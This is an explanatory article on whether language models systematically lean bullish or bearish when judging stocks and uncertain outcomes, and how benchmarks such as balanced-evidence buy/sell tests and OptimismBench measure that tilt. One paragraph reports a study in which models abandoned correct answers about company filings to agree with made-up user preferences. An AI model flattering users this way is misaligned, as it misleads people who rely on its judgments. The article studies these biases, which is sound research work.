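# Bullish and bearish bias in language models, and whether instructions change it

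## What a directional tilt is

People now ask language models to judge uncertain matters, such as whether to buy a share, whether a new company will survive, or whether an event will happen by a given date. Traders call an answer bullish when it predicts a rise or a good outcome, and bearish when it predicts a fall or a bad one. Researchers in finance and computer science have found that many models give one of these answers more often than the material they are given warrants.

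*Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test in which Qwen3-8B, a small, freely downloadable model from Alibaba, was given four invented news items about the aircraft maker Boeing. Two pointed to a 5% rise and two to a 5% fall. The prompt told the model to answer "buy" or "sell", not "hold", depending on which way the evidence leaned, even if it was mixed. Qwen3-8B answered "buy", and its stated reason was that a defence contract and better production outweighed delays in the airliner business.

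A single answer doesn't establish a tilt, since the model had to choose something. Park and colleagues ran the same exercise on 427 large American companies, using a test from *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Qwen3-8B chose "buy" in about 79% of roughly 8,500 answers, a score of +0.575 on a scale from −1 (always sell) to +1 (always buy). Google's Gemma-4-12B and Mistral's 24B model split almost evenly on the same material, so the news items don't force a lean toward "buy".

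A directional tilt is a systematic lean toward favourable or unfavourable answers that the evidence given does not justify. The lean is systematic if it recurs over many cases and persists when the facts are reshuffled. Whether the evidence justifies it is harder to judge, because a forecaster can have good reasons to say "up" more often than "down".

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. A company that builds a product on a model usually puts a system prompt before the user's prompt to set standing rules, such as a role or a tone. Both affect the model only while it runs and do not change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in raw text. The result is a base model, which writes fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into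 an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how the model first learns to imitate example dialogues, and later stages adjust it toward answers that people or other AI systems prefer.

### The threshold model

The simplest picture of a tilted judge has two ingredients. The model reads the evidence and arrives at a score, positive if the news is good on balance and negative if it is bad. It then adds a fixed amount, the tilt, and answers according to the sign of the total:

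answer = sign(evidence score + tilt)

If a judge has a tilt of +0.2 and four companies have evidence scores of −1.0, −0.1, +0.1 and +1.0, the totals are −0.8, +0.1, +0.3 and +1.2. The tilt changes the answer only for the second company, because its evidence is negative and weak. A small tilt therefore doesn't affect clear cases, but it can change the answer in close ones and alone determines it when the evidence balances exactly.

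Real models do not answer every balanced case the same way, so a description of their tilt must include noise. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) writes a model's call on a stock as the sign of the sum of a signal, a bullish bias and a noise term. If we assume, for illustration, that the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a tilt of +0.8 yields the 79% of buys that Qwen3-8B gave on balanced evidence. The same tilt has the following effect at other signal values.

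| Evidence score | Share of "buy", no tilt | Share of "buy", tilt of +0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 12% |
| −1 | 16% | 42% |
| 0 | 50% | 79% |
| +1 | 84% | 96% |
| +2 | 98% | over 99% |

Psychologists have long used a similar framework, signal detection theory, to study how people report whether they heard a faint tone. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell one kind of case from the other, from the criterion, the point at which the person switches from "no" to "yes". A tilt is a misplaced criterion, so it doesn't determine how well a model can judge which companies are better than others.

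Park and colleagues measured direction and sensitivity to evidence separately for investment decisions. They varied the mix of news from all bad to all good, then fitted a curve to estimate the point where buys and sells balance and how steeply the answers respond. Qwen3-8B's buys and sells balanced only when bad news clearly outweighed good, at −0.346. Gemma-4-12B's balance point was +0.004. Gemma's answers also responded more steeply to the evidence (2.8 against 1.8), but this difference in sensitivity is separate from direction.

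Outside finance, models often lean the other way. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked open models whether a tool would help in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They computed the right answer by rule, so the correct boundary between yes and no was zero for every model. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could determine in their main analysis, 18 answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted. In some of them, this was partly a bias toward the word "no" itself, which showed when the question was whether using the tool would be a mistake.

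The same experiment exposes a weakness in the threshold model. The models responded to the sign of the evidence and hardly at all to its size. None answered "yes" reliably more often when the tool helped a great deal than when it helped a little. The claim that a tilt affects only close cases therefore fails for these models. Nine of the 21 answered "yes" less than half the time even for the most helpful actions. In Park and colleagues' test, the investment answers did rise smoothly as the share of good news grew, so the threshold model fits better there, at least where the evidence comes as countable items of equal weight.

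A model's measured tilt also depends on how the question is asked. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) ran a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios. The models leaned toward the opportunities when asked how significant the opportunities and risks were, but six of the seven leaned toward caution on the same scenarios when asked how strongly they would recommend going ahead.

### Errors that resemble a tilt

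Random error is the easiest to rule out because it cancels over many runs. If the error is random, a model's answers will vary between "buy" and "sell", but a tilt remains after the answers are averaged. A vote among several models doesn't remove the tilt either if they share it, as Zhang found with live trading calls.

Poor calibration is different from a directional tilt, and the usual measure of calibration does not show direction. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. The standard score, expected calibration error, groups forecasts by their stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and results in each group, and averages the gaps without their signs. Suppose a model gives 100 start-ups an 80% chance of success and 60 succeed, then gives another 100 a 20% chance and 40 succeed. Its forecasts are 20 points too high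 for the first group and 20 points too low for the second, so it is overconfident but has no tilt. A second model gives a 70% chance to a group where half succeed and a 50% chance to a group where 30% do, so its forecasts are 20 points too favourable both times. The two models get the same score, but only the second has a tilt. Cho and Koshiyama make this point about the error score, which is why their own measure keeps the sign. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, adds that the score also mixes up bias with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a forecaster who knew only that half of all start-ups fail, and gave every one a 50% chance, would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which were more likely to succeed.

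A model with a directional tilt leans the same way, bullish or bearish, whatever the user believes. This differs from sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in *The Price of Agreement* by asking models about company filings and inserting made-up user preferences that contradicted the correct answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 87% to 49%, and Gemini-3-Pro's from 83% to 24%. Cho and Koshiyama tested whether they were seeing tilt or sycophancy by changing "a person is considering" to "you are considering" and "your friend is considering". The answers moved by less than two points in the two models they tried. This is a fairly weak test because none of the three wordings tells the model what the user believes.

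Models also copy opinions from the documents they read. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 analyst reports whose first sentence stated the analyst's rating, and asked models for their own rating with and without that sentence. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when the sentence was removed and 94.6% when it was included. Models also tended to follow ratings that Hu and Zhao had falsified. The analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish and fewer than one in 300 bearish, so a model with no lean of its own would look strongly bullish if it copied them.

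Extrapolation means expecting the recent past to continue. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave the model Qwen3-32B twelve months of returns for large American stocks, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. For every extra percentage point a stock had gained in the latest month, the forecast rose by about 0.39 points. The model was therefore bullish after rises and bearish after falls, and the two could cancel completely over a period with as many falls as rises. Someone who tested a model only after a good year for the market could easily mistake extrapolation for a tilt. The effect also depends on the task. Lee and colleagues gave six models written arguments for buying what has risen and for buying what has fallen. They used each view equally often to argue for buying and for selling, so that a general preference for "buy" could not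 affect the result. All six models leaned toward the view that favors buying what has fallen, four of them by a statistically significant margin.

### Base rates and the meaning of neutral

Suppose that 60% of the stocks in some group will rise over the next month. This share is the base rate. A forecaster who knows only the base rate does best by saying "up" every time, and will be right 60% of the time. If the same forecaster says "up" and "down" equally often, the forecasts will look more even-handed but will be right only 50% of the time.

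Evidence changes the answer only if it is strong enough to overcome the base rate. A 60% chance of a rise is odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. Suppose the news about a company is mildly bad, and such news is four-fifths as likely to come before a rise as before a fall. The odds become 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is still a 55% chance of a rise, so "up" is correct even though the news is bearish. "Down" becomes the better answer only when the news is less than two-thirds as likely before a rise as before a fall. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the base rate enters the threshold model as a constant of about +0.41, in the same place as the tilt. A record of "up" and "down" answers alone therefore cannot show whether a model is accounting for the base rate or is just tilted toward answering "up".

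The 60% figure is plausible. Among the 24 large, mostly technology stocks that Zhang followed from February to November 2026, prices were higher about a month later on 53.2% of stock-days in calm markets and 61.9% after the market had fallen. Zhang also proves that as the bias in the threshold model grows, the model's accuracy approaches the rate at which stocks rise. The model outputs "sell" only if signal and noise together are negative enough to cancel the bias. A larger bias makes this rarer, until the model buys everything. A model that always buys would have been right 61.9% of the time after a fall, even with no forecasting skill.

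The base rate also depends on how success is defined. Hu and Zhao graded their reports by how each stock performed relative to others, and by design about 30% were bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish. A model that rates most stocks a buy may be right about which will rise but badly wrong about which will outperform the others.

Neutrality therefore has to be defined relative to something, either the evidence or the base rate. Under the evidence standard, a model given equal amounts of evidence on both sides is neutral if its answers split evenly. The base-rate standard requires waiting for outcomes and comparing the answers with them. The evidence standard is cleaner and fits the test, since the models were asked which way the evidence leaned and it leaned neither way. An even split is not necessarily the right policy for an investor, though. Shares rise more often than they fall, so a tie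 might reasonably go to "buy", and Qwen3-8B's 79% would then be closer to sensible than Gemma's half and half. Park and colleagues say that neutrality is "not a universal normative target".

Stating the base rate in the prompt is of limited help. In Cho and Koshiyama's test, the tilt vanished whenever the scenario gave the probability, but the model then only had to repeat a number. In Laubrock's test, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and they had to combine a stated base rate with their own evidence. Base models shifted their answers too little, and most post-trained models shifted them too much.

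An investor's mandate can justify a lean even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Cacioli notes that in signal detection, changing the payoffs moves the threshold but doesn't affect the ability to discriminate. For example, suppose a pension fund counts a loss as twice as bad as an equal gain is good. If the possible gain and loss are the same size, the fund should buy a stock only when the chance of a rise exceeds two-thirds. Without further news about the group above, it should buy none of the stocks, even though "up" is the best forecast for each one. A tilt is therefore the lean that remains after accounting for the evidence, the base rate and the user's stated aims.

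The obvious remedy is to tell the model to be unbiased or less optimistic. There is reason to expect such instructions to act on the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on when to refuse requests and found that system prompts changed how readily the models refused much more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. But an instruction can move the threshold too little or too far. For example, one that took the tilt in the table from +0.8 to −0.8 would have a very large effect, and a model that had bought 79% of the time on balanced evidence would then sell 79% of the time. A test of such an instruction therefore needs to check both whether it changes the answers and whether it removes the tilt.

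## Testing for a tilt with balanced evidence

Testing whether an instruction removes a tilt requires measuring the tilt first. The balanced test run on Qwen3-8B measures it directly. If the evidence on both sides really is equal, any lean in the answers must come from the model.

Early tests used no evidence. Chuang and Yang (2022), in *Buy Tesla, Sell Ford*, studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, and FinBERT, a related model trained on annual reports, analyst reports and earnings calls. For each of 2,653 American companies, they gave the models a sentence such as "We should ___ the Microsoft stock" and compared the probabilities of "buy" and "sell" in the gap. FinBERT's average probability for "buy" was above 90%. Differences between industries were tiny by comparison, with both models giving financial firms a lower probability of "buy" by less than one percentage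 point. Chuang and Yang suggest that human language is generally positive and that the financial texts were too. Because the sentences contained no evidence, the result may reflect little more than which of the two words is more common in such writing.

In *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models the same news with the names of 600 Chinese companies swapped in, and most models' scores changed with the name. On some news that mixed good and bad, models from the GPT and InternLM families were markedly optimistic, while those from the Qwen and GLM families were pessimistic. But Qwen3-8B is one of the most bullish models in the balanced test, so a family's result on one task may not carry over to another. It is also hard to say how much weight the good and bad parts of a real news story should each get.

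### How the test works

Lee and colleagues avoided that problem by having a language model write the evidence. They chose 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for five years, because models were likely to know them well. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro then invented four reasons to buy and four reasons to sell each stock, half of them about events and half about financial figures. Each reason to buy came with a 5% rise in price, and each reason to sell with a 5% fall.

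The model under test received the company's name and equal numbers of buy and sell items in random order. As in the Boeing example, it had to choose between "buy" and "sell" and give a brief reason. Lee and colleagues asked it about each stock ten times, reshuffling the items each time, and ran the whole exercise three times.

One of their printed examples is about the oil producer Diamondback Energy. The reasons to buy were a joint venture that would cut the cost of handling water and a share price that looked low compared with its competitors'. The reasons to sell were disappointing wells on newly bought land and little protection against a fall in the oil price. The model answered "buy" because "the net effect is positive", although two rises and two falls of 5% add up to zero.

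The investment-bias score, π, summarises the answers:

π = (buy answers − sell answers) / (buy answers + sell answers)

If a model answers "buy" seven times and "sell" three times, π is (7 − 3) / 10 = +0.4. The share of buys is (1 + π) / 2, here 70%. A score for one stock means little, since a fair coin tossed ten times lands at least as unevenly as 7 to 3 about a third of the time. The score becomes informative when it covers hundreds of stocks.

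Lee and colleagues' scores for six models appear below. They cover two of the eleven industries, and the largest and smallest quarters of the companies. "Consumer defensive" companies sell everyday goods such as food and soap.

| Model | Technology | Consumer defensive | Largest companies | Smallest companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.91 | +0.74 | +0.89 | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.92 | +0.65 | +0.87 | +0.66 |
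| Gemini-2.5-flash | +0.52 | +0.27 | +0.44 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.16 | +0.40 | +0.17 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +0.38 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.13 | −0.23 | +0.09 | −0.16 |

Five of the six models had positive scores in every industry, though Mistral's were close to zero in several. The other model, GPT-4.1, had negative scores in seven of the eleven industries. The gaps between the highest- and lowest-scoring industries and between size groups were statistically significant for every model.

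Lee and colleagues attribute these gaps to popularity, since large companies and technology companies appear more often in training text. The gaps could also reflect past returns. Shares in large technology companies had done very well for years, and a model that had learned this would have some grounds for breaking a tie in their favour. The choice of companies may also matter, because the sample excluded firms that had dropped out of the index. The test can't distinguish a baseless preference from real knowledge while the model sees the company's name. Hiding the name doesn't resolve this either, since Park and colleagues found that it raised π in some models and lowered it in others.

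### The 2026 baselines and the response curve

Park and colleagues ran the balanced test on five open models in August 2026. The table gives each model's score with a 95% confidence interval, along with the switching point δ, where buys and sells balance, and the slope k. Both δ and k come from the researchers' test with unequal evidence.

| Model | π | 95% interval | Share of "buy" | δ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
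| Llama-4-Scout | +0.623 | 0.588 to 0.654 | 81% | −0.317 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | 0.538 to 0.608 | 79% | −0.346 | 1.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.095 | 0.063 to 0.126 | 55% | −0.043 | 1.56 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | −0.040 to 0.040 | 50% | +0.004 | 2.82 |
| Mistral-24B | −0.029 | −0.074 to 0.015 | 49% | +0.015 | 1.90 |

On this test, two models lean strongly toward buying, one leans slightly, and two show no measurable lean. Repeated answers about one company tend to agree, and the intervals account for this. If all of the roughly 8,500 answers were independent, Gemma's interval would be about half as wide.

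In that test, Park and colleagues used four items per stock, from 0 bullish and 4 bearish (0:4) to 4 bullish and 0 bearish (4:0), and fitted the scores with an S-shaped curve:

π(x) = tanh(k(x − δ))

Here x is the balance of evidence, and the function tanh rises from −1 to +1, most steeply in the middle. The score is zero at x = δ, and a larger k makes the curve steeper. Expressed as the share of "buy" answers, this is the same logistic curve that Dong and colleagues fitted to questions about tools.

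Park and colleagues describe x as the balance of bullish to bearish evidence but don't give its units. If x is zero at 2:2 (two bullish and two bearish items), the formula predicts a balanced score of tanh(−kδ), which is +0.55 for Qwen3-8B and −0.03 for Mistral. The prediction is within 0.05 of the baseline for all five models, so x is zero at 2:2. The natural scale is then bullish minus bearish items, divided by four, which runs from −1 to +1. On a scale half as wide, the curve would predict that Qwen3-8B buys 36% of the time on purely bearish evidence. That is hard to believe, because the models in Lee and colleagues' study nearly always reversed their preference when all the evidence was against it. A scale wider than −1 to +1 remains possible.

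On the scale from −1 to +1, the fitted curves imply these shares of "buy" answers:

| Bullish : bearish items | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| 0:4 | 9% | under 1% |
| 1:3 | 36% | 6% |
| 2:2 | 78% | 49% |
| 3:1 | 96% | 94% |
| 4:0 | 99% | over 99% |

Qwen3-8B's switching point of −0.346 corresponds to about two bearish items for each bullish one. The curves' almost perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because each curve has two adjustable parameters and is fitted to only five points, each an average over many companies.

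### Whether stronger counter-evidence overturns a preference

Lee and colleagues also tested how strong the models' preferences were. For the group of stocks each model favoured most, they gave the model more evidence against its preference than for it. When all the evidence opposed the preference, nearly every answer flipped. The flip rate dropped sharply when the prompt included any supporting item, even though the opposing items still outnumbered the supporting ones. Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3, the most bullish models, flipped least. In an example about the oil-services company Halliburton, a model given one reason to buy and two reasons to sell still answered "buy".

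Another version of the test used the arguments for buying what has risen and for buying what has fallen. It kept the number of items on each side equal but gave the opposing ones a larger predicted move of 6%, 8%, 10% or 15%, compared with 5% for the supporting ones. Even at 15%, most models flipped less than 60% of the time. In the published version of the study, the preference for what has fallen is statistically significant in all six models, not only four.

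Lee and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that the models hold on to evidence that agrees with their prior view and discount the rest. A fixed tilt would produce much the same pattern. On Park and colleagues' curve for Llama-4-Scout, two reasons to buy against three to sell should still yield "buy" 62% of the time, and one reason to buy against two to sell should yield it 48% of the time. That calculation doesn't assume that the model treats evidence differently when it agrees with its view. The less biased models would also be expected to flip more, because a model with no preference gives either answer half the time, so its flip rate is near 50% even without extra evidence.

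The weak response to larger price moves may have a separate cause. The models in Dong and colleagues' study gave little weight to the size of a tool's effect. If models treat price moves the same way, a 15% fall counts for little more than a 5% fall, and a low flip rate reflects insensitivity to size more than attachment to a view.

Lee and colleagues' measurements of uncertainty also fit a shifted switching point. They calculated entropy from the probabilities that two models gave to "buy" and "sell". Entropy is highest when the two are equally likely. GPT-4.1 was very uncertain on balanced evidence and more confident once one side had more evidence. DeepSeek-V3 was confident on balanced evidence and became uncertain when the evidence went against its preference. Lee and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3 experienced "cognitive dissonance". A simpler explanation is that any judge is least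 certain near its switching point, and DeepSeek-V3's is well to the bearish side of balanced evidence.

### Are the matched items equally strong?

The items match in the size of the price move, but they can still differ in how certain, soon or believable the move is. In the Diamondback example, the joint venture "is expected to" support a 5% rise, while the disappointing wells only "potentially" shift sentiment, which "could" lower the price. A reader might reasonably buy on that wording. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single model wrote all the evidence and that its biases may have affected what it wrote. They used Gemini-2.5-flash, which is not one of the six tested models but comes from the same family as at least one of them.

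Park and colleagues' test is more reliable for comparing how bullish models are than for identifying neutral ones. Llama-4-Scout and Mistral-24B were given the same kind of evidence, and their scores were 0.65 apart. An imbalance between the reasons to buy and sell can't easily explain such a large difference, but it could change which score counts as neutral. If the reasons to buy are slightly more persuasive throughout, a truly neutral model would score above zero, and Gemma's 0.000 would indicate a small bearish tilt.

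The same model can score differently when the procedure changes slightly. Llama-4-Scout averaged about +0.86 across Lee and colleagues' size groups but +0.62 in Park and colleagues' test. Mistral's 24B model fell from about +0.16 to −0.03. Lee and colleagues always listed "buy" before "sell", while the later study by Park and colleagues alternated the order. Park and colleagues also told each model to pick the direction the evidence leaned toward, and had it always give its most probable output instead of sampling with some randomness. Any of these changes might explain the drop.

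### The effect of forcing a choice

A test that doesn't let models answer "hold" can hide their indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their values and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked what they preferred in general, the models gave one of these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time. Qwen3-8B, which is strongly bullish when it has to choose, mostly answered "depends".

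Forbidding a model to answer "hold" doesn't necessarily create the tilt. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added the option "prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias, and the models' preferences among the remaining answers rarely moved by more than five percentage points. If stock judgements behave the same way, forcing a choice gets the direction of the tilt roughly right but overstates how often it affects a decision. A model that may say "hold" might do so 90 times in 100, buy 8 times and sell twice. Its π would be +0.6, the same as that of a model that buys 80 times and sells 20, but an investor who followed the first model would rarely trade.

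A forced choice can also reflect preferences unrelated to shares, such as a preference for whichever option comes first. Alternating the order stops this preference from adding to π, but it can make a model look neutral when it isn't really answering the question. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave models dilemmas about values with the options labelled A and B. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 chose B in all 20 trials, and again in all 20 after the options were swapped. Averaged over both orders, it chose each option exactly 50% of the time, as an evenly divided judge would.

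A model that always picked the first option would score zero at every mix of evidence. Gemma has the steepest curve of the five models, so it does not always choose by position. Position could still decide its answers at 2:2, where the evidence favors neither side, and so produce its neutral score. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that changing only the position of the options flipped 7.8% of items between an answer and an abstention, while the overall abstention rate moved by 0.2 points. A study that reports π near zero should also report how often the model picked the same position after the options were swapped.

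Swapping the order doesn't reveal a preference for the word "buy". Dong and colleagues measured a similar preference, for the word "no", with their reversed questions, in which "no" meant "act". The normal question gives a switching point of t + b and the reversed one gives t − b, where t is the true switching point and b is the effect of preferring "no", so the average of the two is t. In four of the 16 models tested this way, b was between 3 and 4 on an evidence scale from −3 to +3, and t was within one unit of zero. The other twelve were still cautious after this correction. A similar check for stocks would be to ask whether buying would be a mistake.

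### Why balanced cases are so sensitive

*A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) derives the S-shaped curve by assuming that finer distinctions take a decision-maker more effort. The curve is steepest near the switching point and flattens where the evidence is clear. The slope of the fitted curve is k(1 − π²), which equals k when π is zero and falls to about a fifth of k when π is 0.9.

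Suppose an irrelevant feature of the prompt affects Gemma-4-12B as much as moving x by 0.1, which is a fifth of the effect of replacing one bearish item with a bullish one. At 2:2, this raises π from −0.01 to +0.26, but at 4:0 it moves π by only 0.003. This sensitivity at 2:2 lets the balanced test detect small tilts, but it magnifies accidents of wording just as much. The magnification is greater for models that respond more strongly to evidence.

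The score therefore depends on both the switching point and the slope. Llama-4-Scout has a higher π than Qwen3-8B only because its curve is steeper, even though Qwen3-8B's switching point is more bearish. The difference in π is small, and the intervals overlap. The score's dependence on slope can also mislead researchers who test whether a prompt reduces the tilt. If an instruction merely made Qwen3-8B half as responsive to evidence, the π predicted by its curve would fall from +0.55 to +0.30 without any change in the switching point. To distinguish this from a real reduction in the tilt, a researcher has to repeat the graded test with the instruction in place.

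## Asking for the chance of success and the chance of failure

Most questions that people put to a model don't come with matched reasons on each side. If someone asks how likely a student is to pass an exam, nobody knows the right number to compare the answer with. Cho and Koshiyama's OptimismBench, from July 2026, avoids this problem by including two questions about each situation, one about the chance of success and one about the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, whatever the true odds are.

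### How OptimismBench works

The main test has 60 short scenarios, ten each on academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student who rarely missed a class has revised for an exam but remains unsure of a few topics. The model reads the scenario and gives the probability that the student passes the exam, as a whole number from 0 to 100. In a separate request, it reads the same text and gives the probability that the student does not pass. The instructions tell the model to estimate the probability regardless of whether the outcome would be good or bad. Cho and Koshiyama wrote the scenarios so that reasonable estimates could fall anywhere between 20% and 80%. They asked most models each question ten times and a few models five times.

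Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50, which they counted as refusals to judge. Including them would have changed the scores by at most 1.3 points.

Another 15 items are controls, which either state the probability (a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants) or make it easy to work out (a fair die lands above 4). Every model's two answers were consistent on these items, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the inconsistencies elsewhere.

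The score, Skew, compares the stated chance of success, s, with the chance of success implied by the stated chance of failure, f:

Skew = s − (100 − f)

Cho and Koshiyama average this over the scenarios and call a positive average optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. The table gives the English scores of the 16 models in the main test. For 14 of them, it also gives the lowest and highest scores across English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian.

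| Model | Skew in English | Range across six languages |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | +12.1 to +18.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | +7.2 to +15.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | +9.7 to +15.1 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | +9.1 to +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | +9.0 to +12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | +10.3 to +15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | +9.0 to +11.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | +8.9 to +16.0 |
| Mistral Small | +9.6 | +9.6 to +20.1 |
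| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | +5.4 to +7.8 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 | +5.1 to +7.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 | +2.0 to +9.1 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 | −6.9 to −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | −9.1 to −7.7 |

All 16 English scores differ from zero by more than chance would explain. Fourteen are positive, and the only negative ones belong to Anthropic's two larger models. Across the 17 models in the language comparison, three of which are not in the table, scores typically varied by 7.2 points between models but only 1.5 points between languages for the same model. No model's score changed sign between languages. Each model's skew is clearly stable on these scenarios, but it is less clear that the skew reflects optimism.

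### What Skew measures

Without the brackets, the formula is Skew = s + f − 100, so it shows only whether the two answers add up to more or less than 100. A consistent optimist who gives every venture an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure scores 0, even if only 30% of the ventures succeed. A consistent pessimist who answers 10% and 90% also scores 0. Cho and Koshiyama define optimism bias as overestimating good outcomes and underestimating bad ones. The overestimate raises s and the underestimate lowers f, so they cancel in the sum.

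Their own examples show the difficulty. The abstract describes a model that rates a start-up's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. Most people would call that optimistic, but the formula gives 70 − 85 = −15, which counts as pessimistic. The two answers may not even be inconsistent, since a start-up can survive for years without clearly succeeding or failing. (The benchmark's own questions avoid this problem by asking whether something happens or does not happen.)

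Nothing in the printed materials suggests that the researchers reversed the failure answers before scoring them, which would have changed how the formula works. The prompts ask directly for the probability of failure, and the appendix applies the formula to GPT-5.4's unaltered answers about the exam, 72 for passing and 20 for not passing. Cho and Koshiyama describe the result, −8, as a pessimistic response, although the model rated passing more than three times as likely as failing.

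A little algebra shows what the score picks up. Suppose the true chance of success is p. The model has a tilt t toward the good outcome, and it also adds an amount h to the probability of whatever outcome the question names. Its answers are then:

s = p + t + h

f = (100 − p) − t + h

The sum of the two answers minus 100 is 2h, so the tilt cancels out and Skew measures only the habit of inflating the named outcome. Skew can detect optimism that appears in only one of the answers, but it doesn't reliably give the right sign. A model that overstates success and is accurate about failure gets a positive score, while an equally optimistic model that is accurate about success and understates failure gets a negative one. This makes it harder to draw conclusions from Skew about warnings against optimism or the effects of post-training.

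### Looking at the two answers separately

Cho and Koshiyama report the average of each answer for six models, from a smaller run with five repetitions. The last column of the table below is half the difference between the two answers, (s − f)/2, which is positive when a model rates success as more likely than failure.

| Model | Stated chance of success | Stated chance of failure | Skew | Half the difference |
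|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +1.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −2.8 |

On average, GPT-5.4-mini puts both chances above 50%, with success at 57.3% and failure at 55.8%. Sonnet puts both below 50%, at 43.4% and 48.9%. GPT-5.4-mini therefore looks more optimistic than Sonnet if a user asks about success. If the user asks about failure, Sonnet looks more optimistic, because its answers imply a 51% chance of success, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4-mini. Skew is useful because it measures how far a model's apparent outlook depends on which outcome the user asks about.

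Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise this. They describe GPT-5.4-mini's pattern as joint inflation "rather than directional optimism", but still count it among the 14 optimistic models. They also write that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and is nearly accurate about risks. That holds only if the true chance of success averages 50%, and nobody knows the true average for invented scenarios. If it were 43%, Sonnet's estimates of success would be right and its estimates of failure about 8 points too low.

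The size of the score is also easy to misread because the score is based on the sum of two answers. On health habits, GPT-5.4-mini scored +19.9 and Sonnet −10.2. This 30-point gap means that their answers differ by an average of 15 points, but Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the two models' answers about whether someone will keep exercising differ by 30.

Half the difference is closer to what "optimism" suggests. In the algebra above it equals p + t − 50, so it removes the habit of inflating the named outcome but keeps the tilt. On this measure the six models lie within about 5 points of each other, compared with 21 points on Skew. Four of the six rate failure as more likely than success, including three that score as optimistic on Skew. Haiku and Gemini Pro are slightly less favourable than Sonnet, though gaps of about a point in a small run are weak evidence.

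The drawback is that the result also depends on the true chance of success, p. GPT-5.4's answers of 72 and 20 about the exam average out to a 76% chance of passing, which shows no tilt if 76% of such students pass but is 16 points too optimistic if only 60% do. Half the difference between the two answers therefore measures tilt only when p is known, or when the odds are symmetric, so that p averages 50%. It can still be used to compare models on the same scenarios, because p is the same for each. For instance, GPT-5.4-mini is about 4.5 points more favourable than Gemini Pro.

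A researcher could make the scenarios symmetric by changing who benefits. Suppose a council is about to vote on a bike lane. In one version, the person in the story owns a bicycle shop and hopes the lane passes. In the other, the person owns a car park and hopes it fails. The true chance p that the lane passes is the same in both, assuming the owner has no influence on the vote. If the model tilts toward good outcomes by t, its averaged estimate will be p + t in the first version and p − t in the second. The tilt is half the gap between these estimates, so the researcher can calculate it without knowing p.

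### Recommendations and significance

Cho and Koshiyama's pilot has the same weakness. Models seemed to be cautious when recommending an action but to favor opportunities when judging significance (salience). Those results also come from the Skew formula, applied to separate 0-to-100 ratings for the action and its alternative, and for the opportunities and the risks.

Llama 3.3-70B had the lowest recommendation score, −69.6. Its two ratings added up to about 30, or 15 each on average, so it recommended neither option strongly. The low score doesn't show caution, since a model that rated acting at 20 and holding back at 80 would have scored 0. Low ratings for both options can be reasonable, because the options are not always exact opposites. In one pair, the council either approves a bike-lane proposal "in its current form" or shelves it for further study, and a sensible adviser might prefer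 to amend it.

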